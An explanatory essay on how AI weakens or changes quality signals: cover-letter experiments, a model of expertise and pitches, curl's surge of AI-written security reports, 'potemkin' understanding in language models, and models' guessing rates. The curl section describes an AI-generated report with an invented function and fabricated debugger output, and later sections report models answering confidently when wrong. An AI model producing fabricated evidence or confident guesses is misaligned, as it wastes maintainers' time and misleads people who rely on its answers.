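In the first experiment, in spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies, among them Philips and PwC. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to ChatGPT 3.5 and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company marked each letter without knowing about the experiment.

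ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations overall, and the weakest letters improved most. The clearest gains were in the introduction and the closing section. But the students with ChatGPT had no detectably better chance of an interview. Recruiters based interview decisions mainly on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. Neither improved measurably, although most students asked ChatGPT for help with the section on motivation. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but also introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

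Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that AI helps with the standard parts of a letter and much less with the personal ones. With 137 students, this is plausible but not firmly established. They estimate that AI improved the motivation section by 0.15 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to an improvement of nearly 0.4. A newer model than ChatGPT 3.5 might also write a better paragraph about why someone wants to work at Philips.

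The second experiment found that recruiters could not recognise the letters that AI had helped to write. The participants were 401 people who work in human resources, most of them in Britain and the rest in other European countries, and each marked five letters from the first experiment. One group was told that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and had to say which. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

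Another group knew which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They marked those letters no lower than the guessing group did, but they gave higher marks to strong letters they knew a student had written alone, and they were more likely to invite those students to an interview. This is consistent with a good letter still being informative when the reader knows a person wrote it. However, there were only two strong letters without AI help, so the size of the effect may partly depend on those particular letters.

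Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results to model a job market in which the best companies try to hire the best applicants. AI inflates weaker applicants' letters, companies rate everyone lower in response, and some people end up in the wrong jobs. This reduces efficiency by at most 0.8%. Like Galdin and Silbert's simulation, this suggests that employers can become noticeably worse at choosing between people while the market loses little efficiency.

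### When AI makes experts easier to recognise

In Spence's example, AI makes the able and the weaker worker look the same, but that need not happen if able people get more out of AI than others. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) give an informal example in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. The science presenter Cleo Abram, who has no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. The generator helped both, but it helped the artist more because the artist knew which techniques and works from art history to ask for.

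Their model concerns a sender, who writes a pitch, and an evaluator, who tries to infer the sender's expertise from it:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise.

The AI boost is how much AI improves this sender's pitch. The evaluator knows whether AI was available but not how large the boost was. Everyone in the model ends up making the same effort, because an extra hour raises anyone's pitch, and so their reward, by the same amount. Differences between pitches therefore come from the other three terms. If ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, the evaluator's average squared error is

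(1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise.

AI changes ρ, and the direction depends mostly on the covariance between expertise and the AI boost. The covariance is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if non-experts do. Writing V for the variance of expertise, B for the variance of the boost, N for the variance of the noise and C for the covariance, the equation for the pitch gives

ρ² = (V + C)² ÷ [V × (V + B + 2C + N)].

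Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 1, N = 1 and B = 2. With those values, the formula gives the following errors.

| | Covariance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| AI helps non-experts more | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.75 |
| AI helps experts more | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| AI helps experts much more | 1 | 0.33 |

AI has to help experts a good deal more than non-experts before evaluators benefit. Even a boost unrelated to expertise does harm, because it makes pitches differ for reasons the evaluator can't see. If AI improved every pitch by the same known amount, the evaluator could subtract the improvement and lose nothing. In principle, evaluators could also benefit if AI helped non-experts so much more that experts could be recognised by their worse pitches, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

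They tested the model in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 evaluators recruited online. Some senders had worked in either data science or management consulting and wrote job applications for both. Others were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education, and they pitched a new business in each. Every sender therefore wrote as an expert and as a non-expert. They first wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT's help. Evaluators with experience of hiring or investing in the field read eight pitches each, knew which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that the sender was an expert, for a total of 6,440 evaluations.

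When pitches were written with ChatGPT, evaluators liked them slightly more, and the pitches differed less in quality. The evaluators' average estimate of the probability that a sender was an expert stayed at 45%, so they apparently credited ChatGPT with the improvement. They also said they would pay about $39, up from $37, for a background check or market research. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by between 4% and 9%.

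That range combines two measures, and both are weaker than they sound. The 4% is a rise in how uncertain evaluators were. In the model, uncertainty equals average error only because evaluators know how much to trust their own judgment. The real evaluators were overconfident. Their stated uncertainty implied an average squared error of about 0.17, but the actual figure was about 0.30. The 9% is the change in the logarithm of the squared error. The squared error itself rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

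The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Answering 50% for every pitch would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is better than theirs. They gave a probability above 60% to 36% of the pitches by experts and 32% of those by non-experts. Employers who are better at reading applications might lose more. The drafts with ChatGPT also came second, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

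Whether ChatGPT helped experts or non-experts more depended on whether the sender came from an English-speaking country. Over all senders, Cowgill and colleagues estimate a covariance of −0.012, which is barely distinguishable from zero. It was −0.034 for senders from English-speaking countries, meaning ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and +0.056 for senders from other countries, meaning it helped experts more. On the logarithmic measure, errors rose by nearly a fifth for senders from English-speaking countries and fell by about a sixth for the rest.

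Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the English terms for educational software, even if their general English is poor, and can use them to steer ChatGPT. A non-expert with poor English has neither advantage. If so, awkward English hid these experts' knowledge, and ChatGPT helped them show it. But the evidence is mixed. Evaluators' uncertainty did not fall for the second group, and ChatGPT improved that group's pitches less than it improved English speakers' pitches, although the model predicts the opposite.

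The two kinds of result are easier to reconcile if we separate writing skill from expertise. AI helped the weaker writers most on Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment, which looks like a negative covariance. But some weak writers are experts, such as good programmers who write poor proposals, and AI that helps them makes the covariance more positive. With enough such people, tailoring could have become a better guide to who would do the job well. On Freelancer.com it stopped being a guide at all, so there were probably too few of them to offset everyone else who could now send a tailored proposal.

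## Do length and detail still mark a serious bug report?

On Freelancer.com, nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Software security reports are easier to study because the people who receive them investigate the bad ones too. A well-documented case is curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates that there are up to 30 billion copies of curl in phones, cars, televisions and other products.

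Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how a team of seven experienced maintainers handles a report. They question the reporter, run any code that should trigger the flaw, and work out what an attacker could do with it, which can take hours or several days. They then reject the report, treat it as an ordinary bug, or confirm a vulnerability. The confirmed-vulnerability rate is the share of submitted reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability.

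### The HTTP/3 report

Before language models, people had to spend a lot of time finding something to report, and maintainers often had to press them for more information, as Stenberg described in a talk reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg recalls that a reproducer, code that triggers the flaw on demand, was especially hard to write. Detail was therefore a sign of a real bug, because someone who had found a crash could copy the evidence into the report, while someone who hadn't would have needed considerable skill to invent it.

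In May 2025 the team received a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which described an attack through HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration, instructions for setting up a test, and output from a debugger, a program that shows what other software was doing when it crashed. It also had a rule for detecting the attack on a network and advice on preventing it.

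In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes a bug report naming a function that did not exist in curl. The crash it reported never happened, and the debugger session was invented, down to the contents of the processor's registers. He told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report. The security researcher Harry Sintonen noted that it looked convincing at a glance but was vague about the steps for reproducing the problem, which a maintainer could have tested.

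Stenberg estimated in the talk that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on his blog, each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team works 18 hours per real flaw at the old rate and 60 to 90 hours at the new one.

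Recognisable AI output explains only part of the fall. By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". If one in six of the other reports had been genuine, the overall rate would have been about 13%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also produced many of the reports he couldn't identify as AI-generated, but people may also have been writing more bad reports themselves.

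The project also paid for real flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Someone who thinks a report has a one-in-thirty chance of earning $500 can expect to make about $17 on average by sending it, which is worthwhile if a chatbot writes it in a minute. Reporters labelled almost every report critical. The project ended this bug bounty on January 31, 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

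### "Long and polite means worthless"

Maintainers came to treat the old signs of a serious report as signs of an AI-written one. In his talk, Stenberg listed what gives such reports away: an apology at the start, perfect English, capitalised titles, bullet points in every paragraph, and far too much text. He said human reporters are usually a bit angry. In May 2025, he had announced that he would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop, and said the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help.

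On that record, a maintainer could reject every report that sounded like AI without missing a real flaw. But the record may have been misleading, because the team could count only the AI-assisted reports it recognised. A skilled researcher who used AI to find a flaw and described it in three plain sentences would have passed as human.

Even when the slop was at its worst, the results depended on who was using AI. In the same talk, Brockmeier reports, Stenberg said AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. The people running those tools checked the findings, while those sending slop often believed that ChatGPT would find a security problem if they asked it for one.

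Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 almost every report used AI, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 to 16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. He adds that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the pace had already more than doubled. A maintainer who still rejected anything that sounded like AI would have thrown away nearly every real vulnerability.

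| Period | Reports received | AI use | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | less than half the 2025 rate | – | about 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 20% obvious slop | about 5% |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | almost all | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | – | – |
| October 2026 | about 10 a day at one point | all | – |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | all | 11%, by a stricter standard |

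The May figure comes from *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and the October one from Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. By October, every report ran to hundreds of lines. Unlike the recruiters in the cover-letter experiment, Stenberg could still usually tell that AI had written them, but knowing this no longer helped him because good and bad reports sounded alike.

A report from September 2026 shows how badly the new heuristic could have failed. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic used the company's scanning software to find a flaw in how curl uploads files. A malicious server could use the flaw to run code on the uploader's machine, though only under conditions that are hard to meet. The project rated it "high", the first flaw to get that rating since 2023. The report was detailed and came with a packaged test environment, and the team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg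 calls both the report and the test environment "awesome" in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the archive of his blog.

So the new heuristic lasted about a year. It accurately described what careless people did with the models of 2025, and it stopped working when better models and more capable users arrived. The curl team learned this because it kept investigating reports. Maintainers who deleted long, polite reports unread would still believe the rule, since they would have seen nothing to contradict it.

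Length and detail did not become reliable signs of a serious report again, though. In April 2026, about 85% of reports still did not describe a vulnerability, and those were long and detailed too.

### From invented flaws to unimportant ones

The curl project fixed 24 vulnerabilities in its October release (Stenberg 2026, *curl 8.23.0*), two more than Stenberg had announced a week earlier. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May it had projected 55 for the whole year, according to *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*.

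Reporters now rarely cite functions that don't exist. Their usual mistake is to present a harmless bug as a security problem. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models construct sequences of options that almost nobody would ever use. The behaviour is real, so a reproducer works, but a working reproducer cannot show that any user is at risk. Maintainers have to judge that themselves, and Stenberg says better reports take longer to assess.

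In November 2026 the curl team assessed 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner had classed as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The team agreed about five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The change recommended in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The length of the reports bore no relation to the complexity of the problems.

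The project confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, or 11%, a lower rate than in April. It had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, so some of the rejected findings might have passed in the spring. If ordinary bugs count too, 91% of the findings identified a real problem, compared with roughly 60% of reports earlier in the year, judging by Stenberg's figures. The confirmed-vulnerability rate therefore depends on how strictly maintainers define a vulnerability, and it can fall while the reports become more accurate.

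The share of reports confirmed also varies by chance. The team confirmed one of seven reports in a week in April (*[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*) and none of eight in a week in November (*[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*). If 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, a set of eight would contain none about 27% of the time. Later figures may be harder to get, because most reporters now post directly on GitHub, the website that hosts curl's code, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, says this makes reports harder to count.

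### Was it the models or the money?

Curl's bounty, its reporting platform and the AI models all changed within a few months. When curl stopped paying for reports, it also moved them from HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. People who wanted easy money may have left at about the time the models improved, and curl's figures cannot separate the two effects.

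Stenberg thinks better tools were the main cause. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says HackerOne did almost nothing new that could explain the change, and that many projects outside HackerOne saw it too. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used open-source projects, backed him up. When he asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did.

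This is decent evidence that ending the bounty was not the whole explanation. An audience member at Stenberg's talk also said that their project, which had never paid for reports, had seen a 600% increase in bad ones, so bad reports can surge without a bounty. But Stenberg called his poll unscientific, and the maintainers who answered confirmed a trend without giving rates, so nobody can tell whether their rates fell as far as curl's or recovered as fully.

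The curl figures of "one in six" and "one in 20 or 30" are only a maintainer's estimates from a talk, and the team that reads the reports also decides which are real. Stenberg also hasn't compared long reports with short ones from the same period, which a direct measurement of cue validity would require. The missing comparison hardly matters for April 2026, because nearly all the reports were AI-assisted and typically long. The claim that length was a good sign in earlier years rests on maintainers' experience.

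Other projects have also found that agreement between reporters means less than it did. Different people now send curl detailed reports of the same flaw, and Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy networking software, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. Matching reports from people who had searched the code separately used to be good evidence that a flaw was real, but people who ran the same tool may only have repeated its mistake.

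### Explanations that come with code

By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes. Stenberg attributes much of the increase in contributors to AI, which gives people the help and confidence to take part.

Many of these contributors also let the AI explain the change. Stenberg calls the results "word salad" and suspects that some contributors don't understand the code they are submitting. An explanation used to give a maintainer some idea of whether the contributor could answer questions about the code or repair it later. Even a correct AI-generated explanation doesn't show that. The number of merged changes doesn't show how good the average contribution is, because it leaves out the ones maintainers rejected.

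In its current policy, the curl project asks people to explain problems briefly, in their own "human voice", and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. A short summary saves the maintainers time whether a person or a model writes it. But it may soon stop being evidence that the reporter understands the problem, because anyone can ask a model to be brief.

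## What can an examiner infer from a few correct answers?

A maintainer who takes a good explanation as a sign that a contributor understands the code is inferring broad understanding from a small sample. Schools and licensing boards do the same, because even a long exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject.

### Why short exams work for people

People misunderstand most concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one well-chosen question can expose it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to work out when an exam designed for people is also valid for an LLM.

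They start with all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, including f* and all the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

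if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Nobody who misunderstands the concept would mark every string in a keystone set correctly, so an examiner who has such a set can skip all the other questions.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that an LLM might have. Keystone questions are as valid for LLMs as they are for people if F_l contains nothing outside F_h, even if LLMs have fewer kinds of misunderstanding than people do. If a model marks the whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation is still wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues say it has potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. They call each string it gets wrong a potemkin.

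### An invented example with haikus

Suppose a haiku is any poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misread this rule in only two ways. Some expect 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any three lines totalling 17 syllables. The last column of the table shows a misreading that no person would have. It follows the right rule but gives the opposite answer whenever the poem mentions a colour.

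| Poem | Correct answer | Expects 5-8-5 | Accepts any seventeen | Reverses for colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, no colour | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7-5-5, no colour | no | no | yes | no |
| 5-7-5, mentions a red kite | yes | no | yes | no |

The top two poems form a keystone set. People who expect 5-8-5 get the 5-7-5 poem wrong, and people who only add up the syllables get the 7-5-5 poem wrong. Someone with the colour misreading gets both right but then gets the red kite wrong.

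The test catches only the misreadings the examiner thought of. If some people also believe that a haiku must be about nature, and both test poems are about frogs, those people will pass too. To catch them, the examiner would have to add a 5-7-5 poem about something else, such as tax returns. Examiners have much less experience with LLMs than with students, and what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

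### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, then tested whether models could apply the concepts they had defined. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate new examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples that the models classified. For the biases, psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

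The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which is the share of later questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

Classification looks like the hardest task only because its error rate is scaled differently. A model that guesses between yes and no gets half the answers wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". They did not double the other two rates. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The table shows the unscaled errors, with simple averages over the seven models for each domain, calculated from the published rates.

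| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All questions | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Some of these errors are weak evidence that a model misunderstood the concept. Two models failed every generating task in game theory, but those tasks could require a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. A model or a student could understand this and still lose track of the numbers. Game theory also accounts for most of the overall editing figure, with 630 of the 791 edits.

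For the bias labels, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a stranger's post showed, for instance, "naive cynicism". A competent fourth psychologist would probably disagree with some of those answers.

The classification results in the other two domains are more convincing because many of those questions have clear answers, and models that had just defined the concept still got roughly a fifth to a quarter of them wrong.

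### Asking more questions

One definition is arguably too short an exam. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before they counted the keystone as passed, and checked how the models did on ten further questions. The longer exam helped only modestly.

This is what one would expect if a model's errors don't follow a few known patterns. When a person answers correctly, the examiner can rule out a whole misunderstanding and everything that follows from it. When the errors are scattered, a correct answer is just one more success in a sample. A model that gets a share e of questions wrong at random will answer n in a row correctly with probability

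(1 − e)ⁿ.

Someone with a 26% error rate has a 5% chance of answering ten out of ten questions correctly. It takes about 100 correct answers in a row before an error rate of just 3% would be that unlikely to produce the result.

That calculation also depends on future questions resembling those in the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of questions from an American school exam should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But people usually want to know how a model will do on other tasks.

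### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but stable interpretation, like the person who always expects 5-8-5, or no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write true and false examples of the 32 concepts, then asked the same models in a separate query whether each one was a true example. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which the paper doubles to give a score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, less than 2%.

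They then built an automated test that needs no human labels after the initial question:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and continues only if it is right.
2. It writes five new questions that depend on the same concept and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers. Any unexpected grade counts as a potemkin.

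In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

The average potemkin rate on this test was 0.62. This rate is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either would show a misunderstanding. The test misses cases where the model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate should be higher.

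But the bound holds only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. The grader was instructed to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so it might reject a right answer for a sloppy explanation. A model might also fail to insert the subtle error, and then a reasonable grade of "correct" would count against the model. This could explain why o3-mini, which rarely contradicted itself on its own examples, scored 0.66 here, although nobody has checked.

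### Can people define what they can't apply?

A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them. This matters because a definition is a keystone only if no person who misunderstands the concept could give it. If people can, the experiment shows that definitions are a poor test for anyone, and it provides little evidence about whether LLMs misunderstand things in non-human ways.

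Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so nobody knows what the human rate would be. They offer a selection of model errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. These show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many. Even the critic guesses that people would do better than a 20–30% error rate. That seems likely for haikus and much less certain for the payoff tables. (The critic also halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.)

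The formal account also treats any wrong answer as proof that f is not f*, but a tired person who miscounts one syllable still knows what a haiku is. GPT-4o's failed rhyme might be a similar slip, since the model could identify the mistake afterwards. An examiner who wants to predict performance doesn't need to decide whether it was, because either way a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do.

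### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that the median academic paper evaluates a model almost one generation behind the best one available at the time, and that the lag is largest in papers on education.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on 2026 models. The closest retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models for self-consistency on 491 concepts. The newest, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were leading models at the end of 2025.

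GPT-5.2 had an agreement score of 0.86 when it judged its own valid examples of a concept and 0.69 when it judged its deliberately invalid ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and 0.74. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is statistically no better than guessing.

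So these models still contradicted themselves, but the scores can't show how much they had improved. GPT-4o was the least consistent model in 2025 and came close to perfect on several of the 2026 tests, so the two sets of tests measure different things. Each model also had only about 33 trials per test.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that an examiner would be wrong to accept an answer because the model stands by it, at least in medicine. They compared ten models' consistency with how often the models repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after accounting for scores on a medical exam, where accuracy averaged 90%. The sample was small, and the pattern is useful only for comparing models, since a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict its errors on that concept. Better exam scores went with fewer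 of these errors, so the exam still gave some information about them.

The gap between describing and doing also appears in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), where models competed in simulated markets by choosing locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But the paper also reports a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which suggests that the correct descriptions and actions often came from different cases. Both are small, cheap models, and leading models may behave differently.

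### Predicting the next answer from the last one

Most people judge an AI system by asking it a few questions rather than setting it an exam. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people use to go from one answer to an expectation about the next.

To measure it, they asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. A small language model, BERT, could predict fairly well when people would revise their estimates, and it predicted that they would do so more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

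In their calculus example, Vafa and colleagues compare the model that fails at single-variable calculus with a weaker one that can only do arithmetic. A user will rely on the weaker model only for arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. If the same user relies on the stronger model for equal numbers of questions on arithmetic and each of the two kinds of calculus, a third of its answers will be wrong. Real models made errors of this kind. Llama-2 70B worked out which position a footballer ended up playing after a series of swaps, but failed on a nearly identical question about another player.

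Vafa and colleagues also scored eight real models by how well people's expectations matched their answers. For one question the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

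| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on what people expect about the questions a model will get wrong.

The difference at 99% is tiny, though. The scores imply that people gave a little over a 60% chance of success to questions that GPT-4 would get wrong, and almost the same to questions that Alpaca, a much weaker model, would get wrong. BERT also predicted these beliefs; they were not collected from people who had seen the models' answers. And at this threshold, the rescaling removes almost all the benefit to GPT-4's score of making fewer mistakes. The calculus example shows that a better model can serve people worse, but these scores are weak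 evidence that GPT-4 did.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux have a more specific account of where people's expectations come from. They propose that people judge how hard a task is for AI partly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

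In an experiment with school mathematics problems, some participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and 911 others predicted whether ChatGPT 3.5 would. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment was 10 points for a person and practically nothing for ChatGPT. Participants therefore adjusted less for ChatGPT than for a person, but still too much.

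People judged ChatGPT as an examiner would judge a student. They lost more confidence in it when it failed a problem that humans found easy than when it failed a hard one, and they gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit among parents and expectant parents who saw real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where in the car to install it and about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but only the first is a mistake a person might make. The researchers chose pairs of answers that parents had rated equally useless, and showed some participants the more humanlike mistakes and others the stranger ones.

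Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their opinion of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other group did. When offered a link to Dewey or to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it. A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would deserve that loss of trust, but most of Dewey's answers were highly useful.

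## Do AI systems make mistakes where reviewers look for them?

It makes sense for a reviewer who can't check everything to start where people usually go wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why those places are easy to find. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and someone who can't do calculus will often say so.

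Some checks are designed around predictable human mistakes. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Schneier and Sanders argue that LLM errors are spread more evenly across subjects than human errors and come with the same confidence as correct answers. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

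How errors are spread affects how much a spot check reveals. Suppose a report has ten sections of ten calculations each, and ten of the 100 calculations are wrong. If the author misunderstood the subject of one section, all ten errors may be in that section. A reviewer who checks one calculation per section will then certainly find an error and know which section to redo. If the errors are scattered at random, ten random checks have a 33% chance of missing them all. On average they find one, which doesn't help the reviewer locate the other nine.

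Other checks don't depend on mistakes following a pattern. Surgical teams count their instruments, and double-entry bookkeeping can expose a wrong figure no matter who entered it. If Schneier and Sanders are right, AI mistakes weaken spot checks much more than checks like these.

Some LLM errors resemble human ones. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to an opinion poll. Models sometimes give a familiar place name when the right answer is a less familiar one, as people do when they go with whatever comes to mind first. Some models also retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle. A reviewer who expects authors to tire might check the last pages of an AI-written summary most carefully, but omissions are more likely to come from the middle of the original document.

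The essay doesn't measure how errors are distributed. The school mathematics experiment fits the argument, but errors that are unrelated to what people find hard can still follow a pattern that reviewers could learn.

### Admitting ignorance

The claim about confidence is easier to test, and by late 2026 it was true of some models and not others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then calculates

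guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". A model that never declines scores 100% even if it gets only one question wrong.

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed 88% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed 48% of the time, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. A year later, two of Google's Gemini 4 models shared the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 4%. The firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest before answering. The rate can also vary with a single model's effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

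The difference is large enough to change how much a reader should trust a confident answer. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly (an invented figure). A model with a guessing rate of 4% also answers 1.6% of the questions wrongly, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. If the guessing rate is 59%, about 28% of its answers are wrong.

Models guess partly because most benchmarks give a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. A student taking an exam scored this way should also answer every question. The guessing rates compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether people would guess less under the same rules.

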